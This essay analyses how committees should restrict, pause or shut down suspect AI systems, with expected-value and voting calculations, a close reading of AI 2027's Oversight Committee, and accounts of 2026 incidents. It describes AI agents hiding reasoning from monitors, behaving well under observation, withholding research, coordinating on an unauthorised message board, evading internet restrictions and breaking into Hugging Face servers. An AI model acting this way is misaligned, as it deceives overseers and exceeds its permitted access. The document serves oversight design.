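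- Full operation is worth b − pL.
- Restriction is worth kb − spL.
- Stopping is worth 0.

Restriction beats full operation if kb − spL is greater than b − pL. Moving the terms around gives (1 − s)pL > (1 − k)b, so p must be above (1 − k)b / ((1 − s)L). Restriction beats stopping if kb is greater than spL, so p must be below kb / (sL). Restricting is therefore the best option when

(1 − k)b / ((1 − s)L) < p < kb / (sL).

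Such a p exists only if the lower limit is smaller than the upper one. Cancelling b and L leaves (1 − k)/(1 − s) < k/s, which simplifies to s < k. This is the second premise, that the share of the risk that remains must be smaller than the share of the benefit that remains.

Now take an invented coding agent that is worth 10 a month, in millions of dollars, and would cause a loss of 1,000 if it were dangerous. The committee considers a restriction that keeps 70% of the benefit and 20% of the risk. The lower limit is 3/800, or 0.375%, and the upper limit is 7/200, or 3.5%. Here is what each option is worth at four different probabilities:

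| Probability that the agent is dangerous | Full operation | Restriction | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3% | −20 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | −40 | −3 | 0 |

Suppose instead that the restriction still costs 30% of the benefit but leaves 90% of the risk, perhaps because it blocks the wrong actions. Restricting would then be better than full operation only if p is above 3%, and better than stopping only if p is below about 0.8%. No probability satisfies both conditions, so the committee should not use this restriction. It should let the agent run unrestricted if p is under 1% and stop it if p is over 1%.

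Stopping is worth less than zero if it does harm, for example by interrupting a hospital's work or driving customers to a less careful company. If that harm is c, restricting is better than stopping when p is below (kb + c)/(sL). With c = 5, the upper limit in the original example rises from 3.5% to 6%. The lower limit doesn't change, because c doesn't affect the choice between restriction and full operation. Since a larger c raises the upper limit, anyone who wants to keep a system running has a motive to exaggerate it, so a committee should ask for evidence of the harm from stopping as well as of the danger.

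These numbers are only illustrations. In practice p and s will be rough judgments, and a committee probably cannot tell 3% from 4%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A formula could create the same false sense of safety. The committee can still compare s and k, because it can often judge whether a measure is aimed at the danger even when it has little idea how large the danger is.

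### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that good months can make up for a loss. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that weighing harm against benefit this way suits local harm, which people can estimate from past data, but not harm that spreads and cannot be undone. An irreversible disaster also destroys the benefit of every later month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of two competing AI firms, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

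Small risks then accumulate. If a restricted system had a 0.2% chance each month of causing such a disaster, the chance over five years would be about 11%. A restriction that is sensible for a month could therefore be a bad permanent arrangement. Pausing development wouldn't necessarily help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk depends on how far existing AI exceeds what safety methods can handle, so it persists during a pause until those methods catch up.

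Running a system also produces evidence, which the formula leaves out. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using a technology at a larger scale, from learning by waiting. They study a regulator facing a firm that may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. They find that a cap on how fast the firm can scale up, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case outcome. Scaling up slowly keeps open the option of halting later. But the scale can never decrease in their model, so the result supports expanding a system cautiously more directly than it supports cutting one back.

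Evidence from restricted operation can change the decision about the coding agent. At a 5% probability of danger, restriction is worth −3 for the month, so stopping is better under the formula. But suppose a month of restricted operation would show for certain whether the agent is dangerous. There is a 95% chance that it is safe and can earn 10 the following month, which is worth 9.5 on average, and if it is dangerous the committee stops it. Restriction is then worth 6.5 over the two months, compared with 0 for stopping the agent for good. The committee could also stop the agent for a month and test it offline, which would be worth 9.5 if the tests were certain to show whether it is dangerous. Restriction is better only if the tests have less than about a 68% chance of showing this. The committee therefore needs to know what it would learn from running the agent that it couldn't learn from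 offline tests.

This also explains the cap on Cruise's fleet in August 2023. The cap cut rides and crashes by roughly the same share, so s roughly equalled k, and the cap could never be the best option under the formula. The investigation that went on in the meantime justified it.

Evidence from a running system is much weaker if the system behaves well because people are watching. Suppose the committee starts with a 5% probability that an agent is dangerous, and the agent then runs for a month without an incident. If a dangerous agent would have had an 80% chance of causing an incident in that time, and a safe one never causes a false alarm, the probability of danger falls to about 1%. If a dangerous agent can tell that it is being observed and would have had only a 10% chance of causing an incident, the probability falls only to about 4.5%. In the example, the committee would restrict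 the agent at 1% but stop it at 4.5%.

Some signs suggest that the less favourable assumption is becoming more realistic. OpenAI has mainly checked how its models behave by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and Pachocki says the company is progressively less able to rely on this. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully," one researcher said of models smarter than people. Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a model's internal workings can help. Until such methods are dependable, a system's good behaviour under close observation is weak evidence of how it would behave without that observation, and restricted systems are usually the most closely observed.

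### Those who disagree

Some people would stop a system whenever they suspected misalignment. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the reasoning behind this view, though they are writing about future systems smarter than people. They argue that nobody can reliably explain an AI's choices or predict its behaviour in circumstances its training did not cover, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They note that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against disasters that are far smaller and less likely.

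The calculation shows why high stakes favour stopping. If the probability of danger is 10%, restricting the coding agent beats stopping it only if the restriction leaves less than 7% of the risk. If the possible loss is also a thousand times larger, the restriction must leave less than 0.007%. Evidence that any restriction meets that standard is hard to imagine, particularly if the system might be trying to evade it.

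But "stop whenever you suspect misalignment" needs a definition of suspicion. Scher and colleagues report that current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, yet their agreement would keep existing AI applications available while halting the development of stronger ones. They evidently don't think that every sign of misalignment justifies a shutdown. The important question is whether the system is capable enough to do something irreversible. A supporter of restriction can accept this too, so much of the disagreement is about how capable the suspect system is and how confident anyone can be about that.

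Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, with several companies in several countries scaling up slowly and openly. This resembles restriction because work would continue under limits, but it depends on an international agreement that no company committee could produce by itself.

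Others think that safety restrictions already sacrifice too much. The debate about open-weight models has made this view prominent. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), researchers and startups argue that broad access is essential to competition and scientific progress. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that closer scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that a developer cannot restrict copies it no longer controls.

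A committee inside a company deals with a different problem, but it can make the mistake these critics describe. It hears about incidents in detail but seldom hears from a researcher who abandoned a project because a filter kept blocking it. If the coding agent were really worth 30 a month and not 10, the lower limit for restriction would rise from 0.375% to about 1.1%, and restricting the agent at 1% would do more harm than good.

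Finally, some argue that a committee that can only stop a system will rarely act. The calculation gives this view some support, since such a committee should leave the coding agent alone until the probability of danger reaches 1%, while one that can also restrict the agent should act from 0.375%. In practice the gap is probably wider, because a shutdown loses a company customers and damages its reputation, so its managers will demand strong evidence first. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown.

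Anthropic's history is a partial example. Under its earlier policy, the company would stop training if its models crossed a certain threshold and it could not be certain they were safe. In February 2026 it replaced this rule with more flexible responses. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The rule covered training, not the operation of existing models, but its replacement suggests that an all-or-nothing commitment may not last once keeping it means falling behind competitors.

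Critics interpret the same event in the opposite way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. Their complaint also applies to restriction, because a committee with nine measures to choose from can pick the mildest, then the next mildest after the next incident, and never get to shutting the system down. One protection is to decide beforehand which findings would require a shutdown, while nobody yet knows whose project it would interrupt.

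## A worked scenario: the Oversight Committee in AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a committee must decide whether a company may keep using an AI system that some of the company's own researchers distrust. The story is fiction written to explore a forecast, and it follows AI development from 2025 onwards, often month by month. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

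The authors wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they restarted the draft from scratch many times. They also ran tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis. The story has two endings, which split at the committee's vote. The authors first wrote the ending they found most plausible, in which the company carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. For the other ending, they started from the same point and looked for the course of events most likely to leave humans in control.

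The happier ending is therefore no evidence that restricting a dangerous system works, because its events were chosen to make the restriction work. AI 2027 also invents the vote and assumes from the start that the system is dangerous, which a real committee would not know. A harmless system might have set off the same alarms, and the company would then have lost its lead for nothing by being cautious. But the story is specific enough for readers to check each step. Some found a weak one, and the lead author later conceded the point.

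### A leaked memo and a divided committee

By September 2027 in the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that surpasses the best humans at AI research. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only internally, with hundreds of thousands of copies doing research and the model also handling the company's cybersecurity. An older, weaker model, Agent-3, checks the code Agent-4 writes. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

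Agent-4 is misaligned, but OpenBrain's safety researchers have only indirect signs of this. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research tasks when they add random noise to it, which should make a model worse. Probes that read its internal activity detect thoughts about AI takeover during unrelated work. The researchers have also deliberately built misaligned models and found that the company's methods could not reliably detect or fix the misalignment. Their critics answer that probes and stress tests often give false alarms, and that Agent-4 could do little harm anyway while Agent-3 watches it in a secure data centre.

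The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 until it can finish further tests, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. Management is interested but hesitates. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House is worried about misalignment, lost jobs and how powerful a private company has become, and decides that it needs more control over OpenBrain. It expands an existing contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

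The committee has binding power because it is part of the company's management, though this power comes from a contract rather than a law. It would not exist if the researchers had missed the problem or nobody had leaked the memo. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would miss the problem.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that trusting it further carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. If work slowed, the government could protect the lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with a military attack, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both seem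 extreme. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

Neither measure restricts what Agent-4 is allowed to do, so a committee member who found the evidence worrying but weak would have to choose between stopping it completely and letting it continue almost as before.

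### The vote to continue

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally. OpenBrain edits the Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. These changes remove the warning signs without fixing the underlying fault.

After the vote, the committee can no longer see the signs that prompted the debate, and it cannot tell whether the retraining removed their cause. The researchers who lost the vote cannot reopen the case, and the company ignores the urgent memos they keep writing.

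By November, Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5. The committee is more confident than ever, having already decided that things were probably fine and seen nothing bad seem to happen since. China is still close behind. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy and keeps the old monitoring system. Agent-2, a much older model, does most of the monitoring because Agent-3 costs more to run than Agent-5, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a weaker system.

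A fixed review date and a list of findings that would reopen the case might have helped. Neither would have been enough, because by then nearly all of the committee's evidence came from AI systems it could not check independently. The best time to set such conditions was October, when people could still understand much of the research.

### The vote to slow down

In the second ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 the other way, with only two members changing sides. Those who want to race ahead are still strong, and Agent-4 keeps running, but OpenBrain locks the memory shared by Agent-4's copies. The copies could previously pass thoughts to one another directly, in a form that people could hardly read. Now they have to send messages in English over Slack, as human employees do.

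The lock limits communication between copies, which is one of the newer and less tested restrictions described earlier. It makes coordination harder and makes the copies' messages readable. Weaker models are fast enough to read all the messages, and with their help the researchers collect false statements to train a new lie detector. OpenBrain already had lie detectors but had ignored them because they gave so many false alarms. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment experts, which makes its team five times as large and less prone to groupthink.

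The enlarged team isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each one the same questions about its research. Their general answers agree, but their answers to detailed follow-up questions contradict one another. The team concludes that Agent-4 has been withholding research that would have helped people control its successors. On this evidence, OpenBrain's leaders shut Agent-4 down and return to older models. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that most people would have needed far less evidence to do so.

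If the committee had left Agent-4 alone, the copies would have kept coordinating in a form nobody could follow, and the outside experts would have had much less evidence to examine. The choice between restricting Agent-4 and shutting it down immediately is closer. A shutdown would have ended the coordination more reliably and still allowed the most revealing test, because a company that stops using a model can question frozen copies of it in isolation. The committee needed to keep Agent-4 at work only to get a continuing flow of messages.

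The stronger argument for the restriction is that the committee would accept it. The members had just heard the case for stopping all use of Agent-4, and even those who wanted to slow down did not immediately order a stop. The lock let them act on weak evidence while they looked for better evidence. They also took a considerable risk, because Agent-4 really was dangerous and kept working in the meantime. A more careful committee might have taken cybersecurity away from Agent-4 on the first day, because a suspect system should not be guarding the network it runs on.

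OpenBrain loses its lead during the slowdown. Its replacement model, Safer-1, speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up by December. OpenBrain recovers only because the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to close the leading projects of five other American companies and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. No company committee could order that, so a committee whose company slows down alone has little reason to expect the same recovery.

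A footnote qualifies the account of the shutdown. OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because research has become too fast for people to keep up unaided and the company believes it can keep the model under control.

### Whether the model would have accepted the restriction

Readers found Agent-4's passivity unconvincing. The AI is better than any human at hacking and knows that people suspect it, yet it lets them lock its memory and then shut it down. One reader asked why it had not prepared for this while the committee was still debating.

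One of the authors replied that Agent-4 might be far better at AI research than at company politics, and that any attempt to escape would have been very risky for it. The author also hoped the committee would be sensible enough to decide out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before it could react. The reader answered that doing nothing was risky for Agent-4 too, and that locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from Agent-4 because it was in charge of cybersecurity. The author called this the best objection so far, though nobody had played Agent-4 that way in the team's exercises.

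The reader has the stronger argument. A committee that meets in private still cannot keep a new restriction secret if engineers must first build it on a network that the suspect system watches. Engineers can avoid this by building and testing the lock as a routine feature before anyone has a reason to use it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues state twice that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They think slowing down was the better choice at the vote, but they do not endorse many of the decisions that follow. They describe the ending as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through with some luck, and they say it relies on optimistic assumptions about how easily people could align such systems.

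Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project (January 2026), drops the assumption of an easy shutdown. In it, Agent-4 resists, and OpenBrain has two strong American competitors. OpenBrain again locks the shared memory after the leak, but a copy of Agent-4 is already in China, where the lock has no effect. The White House has Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, test each other. The results are hard to interpret but suggest that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. China also stops using it, but more copies escape first, and over a dozen countries end up running it. In the end, the AI systems strike a bargain that leaves humanity a quarter of the resources of space.

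In this version, restriction and shutdown both fail because they come after the model has left the company's control. A standing rule that kept Agent-4 out of cybersecurity from the beginning might have helped more than either. The President's standard of proof, "more likely than not", is also very high. It requires a probability above 50%, whereas the invented coding agent in the earlier calculation was worth stopping at 3.5%, with far less at stake. But America loses less by stopping in Veld's story than in the original, because Elara-3 can take over much of the work.

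In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that the original is flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and writes that a real system would probably find some way to resist. But he finds Veld's version a little too fast and too optimistic, and says that the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have followed.

### A committee that comes to hold the power

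In the original slowdown ending, the committee solves the problem it first faced but then becomes a danger itself. After the mergers, it has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the Spec. The models must put the committee's formal orders above those of individual project leaders, and must not help anyone make unapproved changes to the goals of future models. Every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all interactions with the models. The logs leave out consumer data to protect privacy. This doesn't create a loophole, because consumers do not yet have access to the strongest models.

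The open logs stop any member from secretly using a superhuman adviser to plot against the others, but they don't protect people outside the committee, who cannot read them. During the 2028 election, the members argue about which candidates may have help from the AI, and they eventually give both major parties the same access. Some do so on principle, but they also know a colleague could go to the press. When the opposition candidate asks for Congress to control the AI instead of an unelected committee, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. The members also discuss whether they need safeguards against their own hunger for power, but they mostly avoid answering.

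Kokotajlo and colleagues do not expect this to last. Once people understand how much power the committee has, they will want that power back, and the members will have to give it up or use the AI to undermine democracy. Members who care about democracy might alert Congress, and a divided committee could not easily turn the AI against it. But others might be ambitious, or afraid of what an investigation would reveal about their past, and the AI could offer them a safe and bloodless way to stay in charge. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible.

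Members of the group have since been blunter. Alex Kastner writes in the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* that the team sees this extreme concentration of power as a "less-than-desirable component" of the ending. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, sums up the likely outcomes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as "oligarchy or extinction".

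The danger comes mostly from the committee's power to give the AI orders. The committee did not need that power to restrict Agent-4, and a committee that can only forbid things cannot tell a model to win an election. It could still abuse its power over who may use a system. The decision about the two parties was of this kind, and a partisan majority could have shut one of them out. In Veld's scenario, power is shared a little more widely because the United States offers its closest allies votes on a few high-stakes decisions, though the American members alone decide most everyday ones.

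The AI Futures Project set out what it would actually recommend in a third scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. As Alexander explains the plan, the United States and China agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use them for roughly ten years under heavy restrictions. The systems run in guarded data centres, AI from other companies and countries monitors everything they do, and people investigate anything that looks suspicious. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan delays building one.

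The shared ceiling would remove the argument that decided the first vote, which was that a rival was two months behind. But the ceiling would last only as long as both governments kept to it, and Alexander considers a collapse of the agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly. He points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

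## What the committee may decide, by what vote and how fast

In *AI 2027*, the committee could decide almost anything about Agent-4. A real committee may be able to make only some of those decisions. In its technical report on the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI commits to clarifying who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, impose containment measures and approve a return to service. A company could give each of these decisions to a different person or group.

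### Seven powers

The table describes a typical company. A charter, contract or law can change any of the entries.

| Power | Who can overrule the committee | Who carries the decision out |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Management, by withholding or delaying reports | The staff who run the system and its monitors |
| To advise | Management, by declining | Management, if it agrees |
| To delay a change | Nobody until the time runs out, then management | The team that planned the change |
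| To refuse a request | The board of directors | The team that made the request |
| To impose a restriction | The board | The engineers who control the setting |
| To order shutdown | The board | Engineers, often with a cloud provider |
| To lift a restriction | The board, or a regulator with its own order in force | The engineers who control the setting |

A committee that can only refuse requests cannot act until someone makes one. It can turn down a plan to give an email assistant access to the company's accounts, but it cannot intervene if the assistant starts misusing the permissions it already has. If the committee can also impose restrictions, it can act without waiting for a request.

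The company also needs the technical means to carry out each order. In August 2026 OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of job, agent or test. Without such tools, engineers ordered to stop all cybersecurity tests may have to find them one at a time. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* describes a bill in the US Congress that would require companies to stay able to slow, suspend or shut down their models.

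Lifting a restriction deserves particular care, because the people who want the system back are often the ones who decide that it is safe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example. On 5 July the company's security team began investigating an outage in Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages to agents under test. The team removed exposed credentials, blocked one known route of attack and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access through the rebuilt server. The repairs had addressed the known faults, but the leaders handling the incident did not know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May.

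### The default rule

The default rule determines whether the system carries on or stops when the committee does not decide. Committees fail to decide for ordinary reasons, such as a late test result, a tied vote or too few members at a meeting. Suppose two companies each give a committee the same veto over an email assistant's permission to send mail. In one company, the assistant may send until the committee objects, so it keeps sending if a meeting is cancelled. In the other, the permission expires every three months unless the committee renews it, so the assistant loses the permission if the renewal meeting is cancelled.

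What happens by default when the committee doesn't act also affects how quickly it gets information. If the system runs until someone objects, managers who want to keep it running have little reason to hand over a worrying log. If it stops unless the committee renews its permission, those managers will press for a meeting and bring whatever the committee has asked to see.

Members of Congress had no such leverage over OpenAI after the hack. Casar (2026), a Democratic representative from Texas, complained to OpenAI that it had not released the logs he requested, and asked for full answers by 15 September. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Anthropic had not released its logs either. A committee with a renewal rule could have let the permission lapse until it received the logs.

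OpenAI used both defaults in one summer. Casar writes that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let the tests continue each time. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. After OpenAI discovered its part in the hack, it reversed the default. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs individually to decide which could resume. Many jobs involving Astra, its upcoming model, were still paused on 18 August.

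The earlier default looks much worse in hindsight, when it is clear which two alerts mattered, but the company may have received many others that did not. OpenAI reports that the later default came at great cost and delayed its research.

A committee with forty renewals on its agenda will probably approve most of them without much discussion. A lapse can also do harm, for example if a hospital loses its scan-reading tool because two committee members are on holiday. Instead of ending entirely, the permission can narrow when it lapses, so that the email assistant can still draft messages but not send them. A renewal rule is best where wrongly letting the system run for a month would do more damage than wrongly interrupting it for a month.

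### Triggers, expiry dates and lifting conditions

A trigger can impose a restriction without a vote, or it can require the committee to meet. Some triggers depend on a model's abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever a model this strong used tools in training or tests, and from then on it extended that requirement to all of Astra's tool use.

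Other triggers depend on what a system does. OpenAI is drawing up a list of these triggers, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, with a response for each level of severity. For training runs, it plans to separate misbehaviour that calls for immediate containment from misbehaviour that engineers can correct during the run or before the next one.

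A trigger has to come early enough for the restriction to work. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks several dangerous abilities, including "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a deployed model. If a committee waited for clear proof of this ability, its restriction might have no effect. It should set the trigger at an earlier warning sign, such as a model interfering with a monitor in a test.

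An expiry date on a permission protects people when the committee fails to meet, but an expiry date on a restriction gives the system its powers back if the committee does nothing. It is usually better to give a restriction a review date and keep it in force until the committee lifts it. If the committee is slow, users then have to work with a restricted system for longer, so they need a way to demand the review once its date has passed.

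The lifting condition sets out what has to change before a restriction ends. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold in August while the company looked for more evidence of alignment, but it did not publish a standard for how much evidence would be enough. Its requirements for ordinary research jobs, such as stronger isolation from the internet, are easier for an engineer to check. A committee will find it much easier to resist pressure to lift a restriction early if it has named the test, the required result and the person who will judge it.

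A committee approves a particular system for a particular job. If either one changes, the committee's evidence may no longer apply, even though the approval is still formally valid. OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure during the kind of evaluation that led to the hack. It found that the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the same model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A committee that had approved the model on evidence from ChatGPT would therefore have known very little about the risk in internal tests.

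New tools cause the same problem. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share designed to take actions. An approval should therefore name the model version, the tools, the users and the purpose, and end when any of them changes. The committee can exempt routine changes, such as small repairs, so that approvals don't take up all its time, provided that the committee, not the team making the change, decides what counts as routine.

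### How many votes

Suppose a committee has five members who judge independently and vote accordingly. If the system is dangerous, each member recognises the danger with probability 0.6. If it is safe, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.2.

The probability that exactly k members vote for a restriction is C(5,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(5−k) if the system is dangerous, where C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of five. For a safe system, 0.2 and 0.8 replace 0.6 and 0.4. If the committee needs three votes, the probability that it catches a danger is the sum for three, four and five votes:

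0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778 ≈ 0.68.

A three-vote rule catches 68% of dangers and restricts 6% of safe systems. A two-vote rule catches 91% and restricts 26%, and a one-vote rule catches 99% but restricts 67%.

The right number of votes depends on what a mistake costs. Each vote for a restriction multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 0.6/0.2, or 3. Each vote against multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or 1/2. The invented coding agent from the earlier calculation was worth restricting if its probability of being dangerous was between 0.375% and 3.5%, and worth stopping above that. If the committee starts from a probability of 1%, its votes have these implications:

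| Members who see a danger | Probability that the agent is dangerous | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | Full operation |
| 1 | 0.2% | Full operation |
| 2 | 1.1% | Restriction |
| 3 | 6.4% | Stopping |
| 4 | 29% | Stopping |
| 5 | 71% | Stopping |

So two votes should be enough to restrict this agent and three to stop it. A mistaken restriction costs $3 million a month, compared with $10 million for a mistaken stop, and the committee can undo it once it discovers the mistake. A restriction that cost only 5% of the agent's benefit and still removed 80% of the risk would be worthwhile above a probability of about 0.06%, so one vote would be enough.

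Lifting the restriction should take more votes than imposing it, for the same reason. If two worried members are enough to justify the restriction, the committee should lift it only when at most one member is still worried, which means four of the five must vote to lift. In a new and independent round of judgments under this rule, the committee would lift the restriction on a dangerous system 9% of the time and on a safe one 74% of the time. With a simple majority, it would lift the restriction on a safe system 94% of the time, but also on a dangerous one 32% of the time.

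Managers who lose such a vote may ask for another. If the members judged afresh every month, with new, independent errors, the four-vote rule would have about a two-thirds chance of freeing a dangerous system within a year. The committee should weigh each new vote together with the earlier ones, so that one favourable vote does not override several worrying ones.

The default rule matters a lot when members are absent. Suppose two of the five members are away and the committee still needs three votes to act. If the system runs unless three members object, all three who are present must recognise the danger, which happens only 22% of the time. If the system stops unless three members renew its permission, one worried member can stop it, and the committee catches 94% of dangers. But a safe system then loses its permission 49% of the time, compared with less than 1% under the first rule.

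### When members make the same mistake

Real committee members will seldom make independent errors, because they read the same briefings and may rely on the same monitoring software. If nobody had told them about the agents' message board, for example, all five would have missed it.

To model the effect simply, suppose that in some share of cases all five members adopt one judgment, which is no better than a single member's, and that in the rest they judge independently. Each entry gives the share of dangers they catch, then the share of safe systems they restrict.

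| Votes needed | Always independent | Shared judgment in half of cases | Always a shared judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99%, 67% | 79%, 44% | 60%, 20% |
| 2 | 91%, 26% | 76%, 23% | 60%, 20% |
| 3 | 68%, 6% | 64%, 13% | 60%, 20% |

If the members always share a judgment, the voting rule makes no difference and the committee is no better than one person. Even if they share a judgment only some of the time, a unanimous alarm is much less informative. Five independent alarms would raise the probability of danger from 1% to 71%, but if the members share a judgment half the time, five alarms raise it to only 3.3%. A 3.3% probability would justify restricting the coding agent but not stopping it.

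To fix this, a committee needs members who learn about the system in different ways, not a different number of votes. It can also ask members to write down their views before they discuss the case, which at least keeps the first speaker from influencing everyone else.

### Agents act in seconds, committees in days

The Hugging Face hack unfolded much faster than most committees can meet. On 10 July an agent found exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts. The next day agents were running commands on the company's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. At one point an agent held back because its task did not cover an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, too short for any committee to convene, and the first agent continued.

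A committee can handle some of this through standing rules, which apply without a meeting. If software checks every tool call against the rules, one committee decision can govern thousands of actions a day. Surapani and colleagues also want people to be able to intervene during a task and contest the result afterwards.

Even a sensible standing rule can fail if its enforcement leaves a gap. OpenAI had disabled internet access for many of the jobs involved, but the agents got online by making Artifactory, which had limited internet access of its own, send requests for them.

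On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a set of standing rules for the models it builds itself. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the draft forbids the models to resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. It also requires them to keep to the tasks they receive and make their reasoning visible. If a model delegates work to other AI systems, those systems must have limits at least as strict and must also obey shutdown instructions. Users and the businesses that deploy the models cannot override the central prohibitions.

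Microsoft's draft code would also have the models treat any violation as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). This addresses a problem OpenAI found in its own agents, which rarely gave up on a test even when it appeared impossible. Under Microsoft's rule, an agent that broke into another company to finish its task would be counted as having failed.

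There is no evidence yet about whether Microsoft's code of conduct works. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft was not yet using the code in training. The company planned to revise it late that year and use it for models from 2027. Because the code acts through training, a committee would still need a switch that stops a model even if the model resists.

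### One person with a stop button

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. One person can act in minutes, which is a big advantage when agents coordinate this quickly, but that person will not judge better than the committee. In the voting example, a single member catches 60% of dangers and stops 20% of safe systems. Letting any of the five members stop the system would catch nearly every danger but also stop two out of three safe systems.

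The person on duty should be able to stop a system but not restart it. This power is safest when it covers only a short stop that others review, so the committee should have to meet within a day or two. The system can stay stopped until then, unless the interruption is itself dangerous. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

People may also hesitate to use a stop button if they expect blame for a false alarm. OpenAI partly addresses this for its most severe alerts, which call safety, security and research staff at any hour. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so those who are unsure do not have to defend a decision to pause.

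### Automatic stops

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies only when staff respond to an alert but remain uncertain. In August OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if staff did not respond within a short time, which would extend the same default to unanswered alerts.

OpenAI told two members of Congress, Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The letter became public on 2 September, though Casar's reply dates it 31 August. People still make the shutdown decision for now, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, with milder responses for lesser ones.

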